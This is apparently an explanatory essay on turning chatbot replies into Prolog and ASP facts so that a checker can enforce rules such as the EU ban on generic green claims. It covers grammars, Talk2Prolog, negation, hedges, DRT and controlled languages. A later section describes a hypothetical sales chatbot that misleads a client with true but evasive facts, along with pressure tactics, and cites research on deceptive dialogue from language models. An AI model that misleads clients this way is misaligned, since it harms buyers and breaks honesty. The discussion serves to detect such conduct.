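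No words remain, so the proof succeeds and the program prints `environmentally_friendly(productX).`

Every first choice was right in this case. With "ProductX is not recyclable", the first `verb_phrase` rule accepts "is" but then fails, because it requires an adjective and the next word is "not". Prolog then backtracks, which means it returns to the last point where it had another option, and tries the second rule, which accepts "is not". Pereira and Warren trace a harder case, "That man that whistles tunes pianos". Prolog first reads "tunes" as a noun, the thing that the man whistles, but the grammar then requires a verb and the next word is "pianos". Prolog backtracks and reads "whistles" as a verb without an object and "tunes" as the main verb.

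### Three faults and how to spot them

The sentence "ProductX is very environmentally friendly" produces no fact. The grammar has no place for "very", so every rule fails and Prolog prints `false`. It also prints `false` if the lexicon lacks a word, if the chatbot misspelled one, or if the text contains a double space, which `split_string` turns into an empty word. To find the cause, a programmer can first look at the output of `words`, then check the lexicon for each word, and finally check the grammar.

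A stricter grammar fails to parse more sentences. In one example, Pereira and Warren add an argument for singular and plural so that the grammar rejects "All men that lives love a woman". This check is useful in a grammar meant to define correct English, but a claim in a chat is still a claim when the verb has the wrong ending. Someone who extends the small program to plurals can leave the check out.

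The opposite fault is a sentence with two parses. Suppose the lexicon contains "green" twice, once as a claim about the environment and once as a colour:

```
lex(adjective(X), [green], environmentally_friendly(X)).
lex(adjective(X), [green], colour(X, green)).
```

For "The box is green", the program prints `environmentally_friendly(box)`. The second reading appears only if someone types a semicolon to ask Prolog for another answer. A program that calls `translate` normally takes the first answer, so the order of two lines in the lexicon decides whether a remark about colour becomes an environmental claim. Nothing in the output gives this away. The remedy is to collect all the readings:

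```
readings(Text, Facts) :-
    words(Text, Words),
    findall(Fact, phrase(sentence(Fact), Words), All),
    sort(All, Facts).
```

`sort` also removes duplicates, which is useful because two parses may yield the same fact. An empty list now means no parse, a list with one fact is safe to pass on as far as the grammar goes, and a longer list means that the sentence is ambiguous. If the list is empty or has more than one fact, the translator can abstain and pass the sentence to a person.

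Capital letters cause the third fault. The program above avoids it because `words` lowers all letters and the lexicon supplies the constant `productX`. Suppose a programmer skips both steps, copies the name straight from the chat, and prints the fact with `~w`, which omits quotation marks, instead of `~q`. The output is then:

```
environmentally_friendly(ProductX).
```

`ProductX` is now a variable, so if someone asks Prolog whether coal is environmentally friendly, it answers `true`. When SWI-Prolog loads the line from a file, it warns only that `ProductX` is a "singleton variable", one that occurs just once. It usually gives no warning if another program adds the fact while running.

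If a bare fact contains a variable, an ASP solver such as Clingo stops with an unsafe-variable error. Before solving, Clingo replaces every variable with the constants it could stand for, which it finds through the positive conditions of the rule. A bare fact has no conditions, so nothing limits the variable. Clingo rejects the whole program, and the other sentences in the same run go unchecked too. This is inconvenient, but much better than accepting the line, because somebody will notice the error.

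### Larger grammars

*An Efficient Easily Adaptable System for Interpreting Natural Language Queries* (Warren and Pereira, 1982) presents Chat-80, a Prolog program that took the method much further by answering English questions about geography. Its database covers more than 150 countries, and it answered most questions within its range in well under a second on the computers of the time. Chat-80 represents "France is European" as `european(france)`, the same form as the fact about ProductX, and "France exports wine to Britain" as `exports(france, wine, britain)`. A version for current Prolog is available under a free licence, according to SWI-Prolog's *The classical CHAT80 natural language system*.

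Chat-80 first parses a sentence, then works out what fills each argument, and finally decides the scope of words such as "no" and "every". The last stage is needed because a grammar cannot settle every ambiguity. Most people would read "Which European country exports no arms to countries in Africa?" as asking for a country that sells arms to nobody in Africa, but it could also ask for one that sells no arms to certain African countries, though it may sell to others. Warren and Pereira point out that both readings have the same grammatical structure.

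They expected users to learn a restricted form of English, which they hoped would work as "a formal, but user-friendly, query language". This is reasonable for a question-answering system, because a person whose question fails can rephrase it. In a checker, nobody rephrases a sentence that fails, because the chatbot writes its replies for the client and gets no signal when one falls outside the grammar.

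*LP-LM* (Wu and Liu, 2025) is a recent question answerer of the same type. It parses each statement with a DCG, stores the resulting term, and answers a question by matching it against the stored terms. After the statement "the black bird flies bravely", it answers the question "who flies bravely" with `black(bird)`.

LP-LM handles ambiguity by attaching a probability to every grammar rule. The probabilities of all the rules for one type of phrase add up to 1, and the probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of its rules. For "Bob runs", the three rules that matter have probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.09, which gives 0.0045. If a sentence has several parses, LP-LM keeps the most probable one. This usually gives a sensible structure, but it hides the ambiguity from whoever uses the result. It is safer to give a checker all the readings, because an unlikely one may break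 a rule it enforces.

LP-LM can also use rules that begin with their own phrase type, such as a noun phrase that consists of a noun phrase followed by "with" and another noun phrase. Ordinary Prolog would call such a rule forever, so Warren and Pereira had to leave these rules out of Chat-80. LP-LM avoids the loop by using tabling, in which Prolog stores each goal it has tried, together with the answers, and doesn't start on the same goal again. In timing tests with sentences of up to 50 words, parsing time grew in proportion to sentence length for most of the large grammars.

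Wu and Liu claim in their title that LP-LM has no hallucinations. They compare it with three language models on four prompts made from two statements, and they show only the first run. One statement is that fir trees can grow in human lungs. Asked what can grow there, LP-LM repeats the statement, while GPT-4o mini answers that fir trees cannot. Wu and Liu count that answer as a hallucination, although it is the more sensible one about lungs. But LP-LM's behaviour is right for a translator, which has to record what somebody claimed even if it is absurd.

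The printed examples also show how easy it is to get names wrong. The fact for "Bob runs" appears as `runs(Bob)`, which in Prolog means that everything runs. The matching fact later appears as `run(Bob)`, and a yes/no question about Bob appears as `run(bob)`. Presumably the program uses one consistent form, since it would otherwise find no answers.

Wu and Liu acknowledge that adding grammar rules by hand is tedious and that LP-LM can only retrieve facts, not reason with them. One way to save the work is to take the parser ready-made. Longo and Santoro (2022), in *A Framework to build Abductive-Deductive Chatbots*, use a dependency parser, a program that determines which word each word in a sentence belongs to. Hand-written rules then only have to convert its output into logic. For "Barack Obama became president of United States in 2009", their chatbot stores:

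```
In(Become(Barack_Obama(x1), Of(President(x2), United_States(x3))), 2009(x4))
```

This covers far more sentences than a small grammar could. But the structure of the term follows that of the sentence, and the phrase "in 2009" puts the whole claim inside another predicate. A rule of conduct that checks for `Become(...)` at the outermost level would miss this sentence but match the same one without the year. Whoever writes the rules would have to allow for every such variation or add a step that converts the terms to a standard form.

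### Talk2Prolog's mapping

Talk2Prolog, a Python program by Fuciarelli and colleagues, is the most systematic recent attempt to fix such a form. It adds each translated statement to a Prolog knowledge base and runs each translated question against it. The program works offline on an ordinary laptop. They avoided language models and kept other deep learning to a minimum so that a person can inspect and correct the rules.

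They start from a standard classification of English clauses by their parts, and each type of clause has a fixed translation:

| Sentence | Pattern | Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps. | Subject, verb | `sleeps(cat).` |
| Alice speaks calmly. | Subject, verb, adverbial | `speaks(alice, calmly).` |
| Bob likes coffee. | Subject, verb, object | `likes(bob, coffee).` |
| Alice is a student. | Subject, "to be", complement | `student(alice).` |
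| It is raining. | Dummy subject | `raining.` |
| Does Charlie prefer tea? | Yes/no question | `?- prefers(charlie, tea).` |
| What does Bob paint? | Question about the object | `?- paints(bob, What).` |
| Alice goes to sleep if she is tired and stressed. | Condition | `goes_to(alice, sleep) :- tired(alice), stressed(alice).` |

Statements become facts, questions become queries, and sentences with "if" become rules. In a rule, "and" becomes a comma and "or" becomes a semicolon. Talk2Prolog first splits a compound condition into separate clauses and replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to, so "she is tired and stressed" becomes two conditions about Alice. It treats passive sentences as active ones, so "Peter is bitten by a spider" and "The spider bites Peter" yield the same fact. For negative sentences and phrases with an adjective, it puts one term inside another, as in `good(grade)`.

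"ProductX is environmentally friendly" has a subject, "to be" and a complement, so it fits the fourth row of the table. The result should be `environmentally_friendly(productX)` or something close. The published summary of the rules covers underscores for compound names and nesting for two adjectives, but not an adverb before an adjective, so the exact form is uncertain.

The mapping covers only the present tense, although Fuciarelli and colleagues think that the simple past would work in the same way. It drops "a" and "the", excludes modal verbs such as "can" and "may", and accepts only "if" for joining a dependent clause to a main one. Predicates have at most two arguments. This rules out three of the seven clause types in the classification that the group uses, those with a verb, an object and one more element, such as "The shop gives customers a discount" and "This filter makes the water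 safe".

### The dataset and the survey

To test the system, the group collected 858 pairs of English sentences and Prolog expressions, because they found no existing dataset that matched single sentences with their Prolog form. The pairs come from several kinds of sources:

| Source of the English | Source of the Prolog | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Online tutorials and manuals | The same | 133 |
| GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI | Online tutorials and manuals | 299 |
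| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 274 |
| The group | The group | 152 |

GPT-5.2 therefore wrote the English in 573 of the pairs, or two thirds of them. Fuciarelli and colleagues reason that a language model has learned the common habits of Prolog programmers and can reproduce them. But the English in these pairs is a model's paraphrase of Prolog, and such paraphrases tend to be tidier than what people write without Prolog in mind. GPT-5.2 is also the system Talk2Prolog competes with.

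The group also asked Prolog users, from beginners to experts, whether they agreed with the translations of 15 sentences, and received 33 answers. Average agreement was above 60%, except for one sentence, which they removed. That is not very high for such short sentences, and it suggests that even people who know Prolog would choose different predicates for the same simple statement. Many objections concerned missing context. Respondents also asked for comparisons such as "greater than", which the mapping did not yet cover.

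### Why Talk2Prolog beat GPT-5.2 in most settings

The main test is whether Prolog can use the translated sentences together. The system translates a few statements and then a question about them, and a person checks whether running the query gives the right answer. For example, given "If X is a human, then X is mortal" and "Socrates is a human", Prolog should answer yes to "Is Socrates mortal?"

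Talk2Prolog got 88% right. GPT-5.2 got 95% when it received all the sentences at once with a simple request to translate them. It scored between 32% and 74% in the other settings, which varied whether it received the sentences together or one at a time and whether the prompt included grammar-based instructions.

Fuciarelli and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. When GPT-5.2 translates each sentence separately, it might turn "Charlie studies literature" into `studies(charlie, literature)` and "What does Charlie study?" into `study(charlie, What)`. Both translations are reasonable, but the predicate names don't match, so Prolog finds no answer. Talk2Prolog also translates each sentence separately, but it applies the same rules every time and uses `studies` in both. A model that receives all the sentences together can reuse the names it has already chosen.

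This explanation is convincing for the settings in which the model received one sentence at a time, but it probably isn't complete. The lower range seems to include the setting in which GPT-5.2 received all the sentences at once, along with the grammatical instructions. If so, the instructions alone lowered the model's score by at least 21 percentage points, even though its earlier names were in its context. Perhaps they led it to produce forms that were inconsistent with each other. The prompts matter as much as the model, and a better prompt or a newer model might change the ranking.

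The lead of GPT-5.2 in its best setting is also less certain than it looks. The test material appears to be the 104 rows of sentences that the group wrote for this purpose. Of the 15 rows printed in the paper, six are questions. If the others are similar, there are about forty questions, and the gap between 88% and 95% is about three questions. The correct answer to three of the six printed questions is "false". Prolog also returns "false" when a constant in the query doesn't match the stored facts, so a bad translation can pass such a question by accident.

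In a separate test of whether the output was valid Prolog, Talk2Prolog did worse than GPT-5.2. It accepted fewer kinds of sentences and more often produced an invalid expression or no expression at all.

### Textbook sentences and chat replies

This test measures a kind of consistency that a checker needs, but that consistency is not enough. Talk2Prolog translates both the statement and the question, so an error it makes in both cancels out. For example, it drops the article from both "the cat" and "a cat", and the query still finds its answer. A translator that consistently used a different name from the one in the checker's rules would do perfectly on this test but never trigger a rule.

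The sentences also differ from those in a sales chat. A chatbot might write, "Great question! ProductX can help you cut waste. We've made it with 30% less plastic, and it'll give you years of use." The first sentence has no verb. The second contains "can", which Talk2Prolog excludes. The third begins in the present perfect, with a percentage and an implied comparison. It ends with a future form and a verb that needs three arguments. None of these sentences fits the mapping, and the 23-line program above would print `false` for each.

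A programmer could add rules for these patterns one at a time, but each new rule would create more chances for a sentence to have two parses. Fuciarelli and colleagues expect broader coverage to take considerable manual work. They are also looking for uses in which people already speak in short, regular sentences, such as giving commands to grinding machines.

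## What a simple fact leaves out

The 23-line translator produces no fact when a reply falls outside its grammar. To cover more sentences, a programmer might write a looser translator that searches for a product name and a phrase from the lexicon and ignores all other words. It would turn any sentence containing "ProductX" and "environmentally friendly" into `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, whatever the rest of the sentence meant.

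Suppose the checker enforces the EU ban on generic environmental claims and treats every fact from this naive translator as a claim by the chatbot. ProductX has no ecolabel or other proof, so the plain sentence "ProductX is environmentally friendly" breaks the ban. In the fuller versions below, `p` is short for `has(productX, environmentally_friendly)`, which goes inside `said(...)`.

### Denial and possibility

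"ProductX is not environmentally friendly" produces the same fact as the original sentence. The checker then raises a false alarm, reporting a violation when the chatbot has just warned the client.

A better translator would output `said(chatbot, 2, assert, neg(p))`. But the solver treats `neg` as only a name, so someone has to add a rule that `neg(neg(p))` is equivalent to `p`, and another that a speaker who asserts both `p` and `neg(p)` has contradicted himself. ASP's minus sign has a built-in meaning, but using it on bare facts is risky. If the chatbot praises ProductX in one message and takes it back in another, the program has no answer set, and the checker can't give a verdict on any reply in the chat.

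In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), language models translating between human languages kept the negation almost every time for most languages. Negative sentences in Chinese seemed to be an exception, but when the researchers read the apparent failures in translations from Chinese to English, they found that 89.8% used an antonym, such as "unclear" for "not clear". A human reader still understands most of the meaning, but a solver would not treat `harmful(productX)` as denying `environmentally_friendly(productX)` without a rule connecting them.

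Translation into logic seems harder. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists dropped and inverted negations among the known errors of language models that write logical formulas. To test whether models notice such errors, Clark and Katz took correct formulas and changed one thing in each, for example by adding or removing a negation, swapping two arguments, or replacing "all" with "some". On a standard set of reasoning problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B rejected 97.8% of the altered formulas. On 2,000 harder pairs of sentences and formulas, with seven to ten predicates each, it rejected only 49.9%, and the other two models tested did worse.

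These rates combine all the kinds of changes, so they don't show how often a model overlooks a missing "not". Larger models probably do better. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the most capable reasoning models translate well when given the predicates in advance.

The naive translator drops the hedge "may" from "ProductX may be environmentally friendly". It is unclear whether the checker should report this sentence. It doesn't say that the product is environmentally friendly, but a client might still buy the product because of it. Whoever writes the rule should decide, and can do so only if the translator keeps the hedge, for instance as `possible(p)`.

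Fuciarelli and colleagues left modal verbs out of Talk2Prolog because they would require modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which goes beyond Prolog. A programmer can still write `possible(p)`, but the solver won't conclude that p is possible when p is true, or distinguish "may not be" from "cannot be". For words such as "maybe" and "likely", they suggest ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which every clause has a probability, but the programmer would have to invent the numbers because the speaker didn't give any. "May" can also express permission, as in "You may return ProductX within 30 days", so the translator has to recognise which meaning applies.

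### Time, comparison and quantity

"ProductX was environmentally friendly before the redesign" is about an earlier version of the product, not the one now on sale. If anything, it suggests that the product has got worse. The naive translator ignores the past tense, so the checker raises another false alarm. A fuller translation could be `during(p, before(redesign))`. To use it, the checker needs the date of the redesign, which must come from the company's records, and a rule that only claims about the current version count. The proof needs a date as well, since an ecolabel that expired last year shouldn't support a claim made today.

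"ProductX is more environmentally friendly than ProductY" could be true even if both products are terrible for the environment. The naive fact is only that ProductX is environmentally friendly. This may not affect the verdict at first, because the chatbot has no proof for either claim. But if ProductX later receives an ecolabel, the checker will accept the sentence, even though the label doesn't cover ProductY.

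The prototype has the same gap. In the scenario Dyoub and colleagues describe, the chatbot also presents environmental friendliness as an advantage over the same products from other companies. The fact `environmentally_friendly(productX)` leaves out this comparison. A separate predicate, `greener(productX, productY)`, would keep it, but someone would have to write rules for what counts as proof. Prolog's operator `>` doesn't help, because it compares numbers and nobody measures environmental friendliness as a single number.

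A naive translator that treats "our products" as a name turns "Most of our products are environmentally friendly" into `environmentally_friendly(our_products)`. The checker then searches for an ecolabel awarded to something called `our_products`, finds none, and reports a violation, even if nearly every product in the shop has its own label. Fixing this with a rule that anything in the shop is environmentally friendly would change "most" to "all".

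First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has no formula for "most". ASP can count, however, so a program can test whether the shop has proof for more than half of its products:

```
most_proven(P) :- environmental(P),
    N = #count { X : product(X), proven(X, P) },
    M = #count { X : product(X) },
    2*N > M.
```

The translator would output `most(our_products, environmentally_friendly)` as the content of the claim, and the checker would compare it with the result of this rule. This check requires a complete list of the shop's products.

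Combining a quantity word with "not" can also make a sentence ambiguous. Most people take "Some of our products are not recyclable" to mean that at least one product isn't recyclable, but the grammar also allows the reading that no product is. Clark and Katz met this problem in their system, which uses a large hand-written grammar of English to list a sentence's possible readings and accepts any formula that matches one of them. In five cases, it accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" for a sentence of the form "Some A is not P". They cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate reading. A translator that outputs a single formula has to choose one reading, and the formula doesn't show that there were others.

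### Questions, reported speech and short answers

If the chatbot writes, "Is ProductX environmentally friendly? Let me check," the naive translator turns the question into a claim and causes a false alarm. Using `ask` instead of `assert` in the wrapper lets the checker distinguish questions from claims. Queries like Talk2Prolog's wouldn't be enough, because Prolog doesn't store them and the checker couldn't look up later what the client had asked. Grammatical form can also mislead a translator. For example, "Who wouldn't want an environmentally friendly kettle?" is a sales pitch phrased as a question.

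In "Reviewers say that ProductX is environmentally friendly", the naive translator drops the reviewers. The verdict under the ban probably stays the same, because a trader who repeats someone else's green claim is responsible for it. Under a rule against false statements, the source matters more, since the sentence is true if reviewers really do say so. One wrapper inside another keeps both speakers:

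```
said(chatbot, 2, assert, said(reviewers, unspecified, assert, p)).
```

The rule that extracts claims from the chat would now miss this one, because it only matches `has(...)` directly inside the outer wrapper. A programmer could make it search the inner layers too, but then it would also count "Some reviewers say it's environmentally friendly, but we can't confirm that" as a claim by the shop.

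Finally, the client asks, "Is ProductX environmentally friendly?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, it is." The reply contains neither the product's name nor the property, so the naive translator outputs nothing. This is a miss, a violation the checker fails to report. The correct output is `said(chatbot, 2, assert, p)`, the same as for the full sentence. The checker's rules can stay as they are, but the translator has to store the question, work out what "it" refers to, and fill in the words the chatbot left out. Linguists call such an omission ellipsis.

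| Reply | Naive output | Meaning lost | Effect on the verdict | Fuller content | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ProductX is not..." | Usual fact | The denial | False alarm | `neg(p)` | Rules that define `neg` |
| "ProductX may be..." | Usual fact | The hedge | Depends on how the rule treats hedges | `possible(p)` | No built-in logic of possibility |
| "ProductX was..., before the redesign" | Usual fact | The period | False alarm | `during(p, before(redesign))` | Dates for claims and certificates |
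| "ProductX is more... than ProductY" | Usual fact | The comparison | Wrong once ProductX has an ecolabel | `greener(productX, productY)` | Separate rules for proof |
| "Most of our products are..." | `environmentally_friendly(our_products)` | "Most" | False alarm if most products have labels | `most(our_products, environmentally_friendly)` | A complete product list |
| "Is ProductX...?" | Usual fact | The question | False alarm | `p`, with `ask` in the wrapper | Recognising what the speaker is doing |
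| "Reviewers say that..." | Usual fact | The source | Probably none under this ban | A second `said(...)` around `p` | Rules that search inner layers |
| "Yes, it is." | Nothing | The whole claim | Miss | `p` | Memory of earlier messages |

### Reference across sentences

The standard treatment of words like "it" is discourse representation theory (DRT), which the philosopher Hans Kamp introduced in 1981. Instead of a separate formula for each sentence, it builds one structure for the whole text. The structure contains a list of the things under discussion, called discourse referents, and a list of conditions on them. "The shop sells a kettle" gives:

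```
[x, y | shop(x), kettle(y), sells(x, y)]
```

"It is recyclable" then adds a new referent, `z`, which has to equal one that is already available:

```
[x, y, z | shop(x), kettle(y), sells(x, y), z = y, recyclable(z)]
```

The shop is also available, so the theory only narrows the candidates. Choosing the kettle requires knowing that people recycle kettles, not shops.

Words such as "not", "if" and "every" put part of the content into an inner structure. "The shop doesn't sell a kettle" becomes:

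```
[x | shop(x), not [y | kettle(y), sells(x, y)]]
```

The referent `y` exists only inside the inner brackets, so a later "it" cannot refer to `y`. This matches ordinary usage, since after this sentence there is no kettle to talk about. The brackets also help a checker, because a translator can turn the outer conditions into facts and keep the inner ones separate. This keeps it from asserting something the speaker denied or mentioned only in an if-clause. Basic DRT describes a text with one author, though, so a chat checker would also have to record which speaker contributed each condition.

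Fuciarelli and colleagues note that Attempto Controlled English, a restricted form of English for computers, uses DRT to resolve pronouns. They suggest extending Talk2Prolog to track references across several sentences.

In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow these limits on reference. "He dreamed of the harvest" can follow "A farmer worked in the field", but it sounds wrong after "Every farmer worked in the field". They generated 9,816 test sentences from templates and measured which continuations six models assigned a higher probability. The four Llama models got around 75% of the comparisons with "every" right, and the two OpenAI models did worse. The 104 human participants got almost all of them right.

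For sentences with "if" or "whenever", the models matched the theory more often than people did. When the next sentence began with "he", people preferred the version the theory rules out. A checker that applied the theory strictly would sometimes fail to connect a pronoun to its antecedent, even though a client would understand it easily. The models were small or old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

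To translate the short answer "Yes, it is", the translator also has to copy the missing words from an earlier sentence. Zhang and Bos (2025), in *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, studied this step with 120 English texts that leave words out (ellipsis), such as "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't". In 71 of them, the shortened part included a negation. They trained seven language models to produce DRT structures and scored how much of each structure matched the correct one. The models scored between 83 and 96 out of 100 on ordinary test sentences, and between 66 and 83 on the texts with ellipsis. Extra training on examples of ellipsis raised the best score on those texts to about 91.

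The best model failed to copy the missing words in only three of the 120 texts, but four in five of the texts contained only one phrase that it could have copied, and a long sales chat would offer many more. More often, the model chose the wrong relation between two parts of the text (22% of the errors) or attached the relation in the wrong place (20%). Another 16% of the errors concerned the order of tense and negation, which can distinguish "it was not the case" from "it is not the case that it was". The score also gives little weight to the errors that matter most to a checker. A missing "not" changes a small part of the structure, so a model can score above 90 and still reverse the meaning of a sentence.

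Pronouns cause translation errors even without ellipsis. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reworded logic puzzles without changing their meaning, had GPT-4 translate them, and passed the results to a solver. Each puzzle contained at most two changes. When pronouns or indirect descriptions replaced names, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on average. Synonyms lowered it by 22 points, changes in the part of speech by 13, and changes in sentence structure by 11.

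In a larger test that combined several kinds of rewording, GPT-4's average accuracy over six tasks fell from about 88% to 57%. It recovered to about 81% when the model had to keep a table listing each concept's symbol and all the expressions for that concept. The table does some of what referents do in DRT. It would also help with "ProductX", "it" and "our new kettle" in a chat, provided that the translator kept the table from one message to the next.

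### Presupposition, implicature and irony

A translator that follows the grammar of "ProductX's environmentally friendly design keeps water hot for an hour" might output `keeps_hot(productX, 60)` and miss the claim that the design is environmentally friendly, which the speaker takes for granted. Linguists call such background content a presupposition. It can be recognised because it remains when the sentence is turned into a denial or a question. Someone who asks "Does ProductX's environmentally friendly design keep water hot for an hour?" does not claim that the water stays hot, but still assumes that the design is environmentally friendly.

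The translator therefore needs to write two facts rather than put the whole sentence under `neg` or `ask`. One fact records the statement or question, and the other, such as `said(chatbot, 2, presuppose, p)`, records the background. The translator also needs a list of the expressions that introduce presuppositions, including possessives and verbs like "stop". For example, "We've stopped using toxic coatings" presupposes that the shop used them before. Rob van der Sandt's 1992 version of DRT treats a presupposition much like a pronoun. The hearer looks for something earlier in the conversation that it can refer to and, if there is nothing, adds the content to what both sides accept. A chatbot can therefore use a presupposition to get a client to accept a slogan without having to defend it.

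Other meanings come from the hearer's reasoning about why the speaker chose these words. The philosopher Paul Grice called them conversational implicatures. He argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by giving enough information, being truthful, staying relevant and being clear. If a client asks whether the shop's kettles are environmentally friendly and the chatbot replies, "Some of them are," the client concludes that the others aren't, because a cooperative speaker who knew that they all were would have said so. But the chatbot can withdraw the suggestion without contradicting itself by adding, "In fact, they all are."

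This makes ASP quite suitable for simple implicatures, since its default rules also give way to further information:

```
suggests(S, T, neg(all(Property))) :-
    said(S, T, assert, some(Property)),
    not said(S, T, assert, all(Property)).
```

The rule works because the suggestion comes from a particular word, but many implicatures come from the situation. "It comes in a cardboard box" suggests a yes if the client asked whether ProductX is environmentally friendly, but not if the client asked how the shop packs it. Nobody could write a rule for every such pair of question and answer.

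With irony, the speaker means something close to the opposite of the words. A client might write, "Very environmentally friendly, it broke after a week." `neg(p)` is a reasonable translation once the translator has recognised the irony, but the grammar doesn't mark it, so the translator has to know that throwing away a kettle after a week is bad for the environment. A sales chatbot has little reason to be ironic, so irony matters mostly for rules that depend on what the client wrote, such as a duty to respond to complaints.

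Pressure can build up over several messages. A chatbot might mention that only two kettles are left, later that another customer is looking at one, and finally that the discount ends at midnight. Each message may be true and acceptable on its own. If the translator marks such messages with the act `urge`, the checker can count them:

```
pressure :- #count { T : said(chatbot, T, urge, Content) } >= 3.
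```

The limit of three is arbitrary, and the rule treats three reminders in a minute the same as three in a month. To distinguish them, the wrapper would need the time of each message as well as its number.

### How true facts can mislead

Suppose a client asks, "Does ProductX use less electricity than ProductY?" It actually uses more. The chatbot replies, "ProductX has a body made of recycled steel, and it comes without plastic packaging." The client writes, "Great, I want to cut my electricity bill," and the chatbot answers, "Then you'll be glad to hear that it's in stock." A competent translator could output three facts:

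```
recycled_steel_body(productX).
plastic_free_packaging(productX).
in_stock(productX).
```

All three are true, and none is a generic environmental claim. Yet the client now believes that ProductX will save electricity. The client expected a relevant answer, so they took the details about steel and packaging as an implied yes, and the second reply confirmed the mistake.

Brunello and colleagues define a correct translation as a formula that is true exactly when the text is true. The three facts nearly meet this standard, but they omit everything that misled the client. The standard suits logic puzzles but is too weak for a rule against manipulation, which has to cover more than false statements. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception to include concealing facts to maintain a belief that the speaker considers false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats withheld information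 as deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. Both depend on the speaker's aim, and translating a sentence produces no fact about that aim.

Asking a language model instead may not solve the problem. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a model's explanations for its judgements focused on factual correctness rather than the speaker's intent. The model often judged deceptive texts truthful because they were accurate or logically sound.

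Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. They had language models hold conversations in four settings, one of which was a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. Each setting had a list of features with known true values. A language model estimated what the listener believed about each feature before and after the conversation. The distance from the truth is the sum of the differences between these beliefs and the true values, and the measure, called belief misalignment, is:

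```
(distance after - distance before) / number of the speaker's messages
```

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.609 for the share of messages containing false information. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 60 conversations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. But the result fits the electricity example, in which a count of false statements would be zero.

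The measure still depends on which features someone has listed. Suppose the client's belief that ProductX uses less electricity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The true value is 0, so the distance from the truth grows by 0.4, and dividing by the chatbot's two messages gives a score of 0.2. If the list also includes the claims about the steel and the packaging, which are both true, and the client's belief in each rises from 0.5 to 1, the total distance falls from 1.5 to 0.9. The score becomes -0.3, and the same conversation counts as informative. Abdulhai and colleagues intend the list to contain the features the listener cares about, which a checker would have to get from the client's question.

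A logic program can use the question more directly, without estimating anyone's beliefs. It can report when the chatbot neither confirms nor denies what the client asked:

```
answered(T) :- said(client, T, ask, Q),
               said(chatbot, T+1, assert, Q).
answered(T) :- said(client, T, ask, Q),
               said(chatbot, T+1, assert, neg(Q)).
evaded(T)   :- said(client, T, ask, Q), not answered(T).
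```

This would catch the reply about steel and packaging, but it would also flag "I don't know" and "Which model do you mean?". It needs more exceptions before anyone could treat an evasion as manipulation. It is still a better basis for defining relevance in the prototype than the absence of a `relevant(...)` fact.

### Why the meaning went missing

These losses have three causes, and each requires a different repair. Sometimes the target logic cannot express the meaning, as with "most" in first-order logic. Sometimes the logic could express it, but nobody has provided the necessary predicate or argument. For example, a `claim` without an argument for time has no place for "before the redesign". And sometimes the translator doesn't use a place that exists. The 23-line program already had a minus sign for "not", so a translator that uses the same output format but drops the word is making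 a mistake.

Brunello and colleagues argue that a translation can be correct even when the vocabulary it uses leaves out a detail. "Every student passed some exam" can correctly become a statement about a single property, `passed_some_exam(X)`, which has no argument for the exam that a student passed. A test that counts such gaps as translation errors confuses limits of the vocabulary with mistakes by the language model, and a developer might replace a good model when the real problem is the missing argument.

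A practical way to find the cause is to have someone who knows logic translate the sentence by hand. If the existing predicates are enough, the translator needs fixing. If the person has to invent a predicate or add an argument, the vocabulary needs extending. If the new predicate records the word but the solver still can't draw the right conclusions from it, the logic is too weak.

That last case depends on the rule. `possible(p)` records a hedge in ordinary Prolog, which is enough for a rule that treats hedged slogans differently. A rule about what follows from several hedged claims together would need a real logic of possibility. In the electricity example, the logic is strong enough and a programmer can easily add the predicates. But a translator that receives only the chatbot's replies, as the prototype's does, lacks the user's question, and improving its grammar can't supply it.

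## Restricting the language or using a language model

There are two ways to go beyond a small hand-written grammar. One is to restrict writers to sentences a program can already translate. The other is to let people write as they like and have a language model translate what they write.

### How Attempto settles an ambiguous sentence

A controlled language is a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has one fixed logical reading. The best-known example, Attempto Controlled English, goes back to work Norbert Fuchs and Rolf Schwitter published in 1995. They proposed converting the sentences into Prolog clauses, according to *A General Framework for Representing Controlled Natural Language Sentences* by Caruso, Dodaro and colleagues.

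Attempto accepts many sentences that are ambiguous in ordinary English, and has rules that choose one of the readings. In "The shop sells a kettle with an ecolabel", the last three words could describe the kettle, or they could describe the selling, as "with a smile" would. Attempto always attaches such a phrase to the verb. In the event notation used earlier for the battery, the sentence becomes:

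```
event(e1, sell).
agent(e1, shop).
object(e1, kettle).
with(e1, ecolabel).
```

Nothing here connects the ecolabel to the kettle, so a rule for certified products matches none. A writer who means that the kettle has the ecolabel has to write "The shop sells a kettle that has an ecolabel".

Similar rules cover other common ambiguities. A clause with "that" describes the noun just before it, so in "a kettle in a box that is recyclable", the box is recyclable. Words such as "every" and "a" take effect in the order they appear, so "Every kettle carries a label" allows a different label on each kettle. A writer who means one shared label can begin with "There is a label that".

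These choices are partly arbitrary, and the one about "with" gives the ecolabel sentence a different meaning from the one most people would understand. But a writer can learn them, and Attempto's parser prints a paraphrase of its reading. If the paraphrase isn't what the writer meant, the writer rewords the sentence.

### Templates in Logical English

Logical English takes a different approach. Whoever sets up the vocabulary declares each predicate as a sentence with gaps. Sartor, Dávila and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Logical English and s(CASP)*, give this template:

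```
*a person* has *a right* according to *an article*.
```

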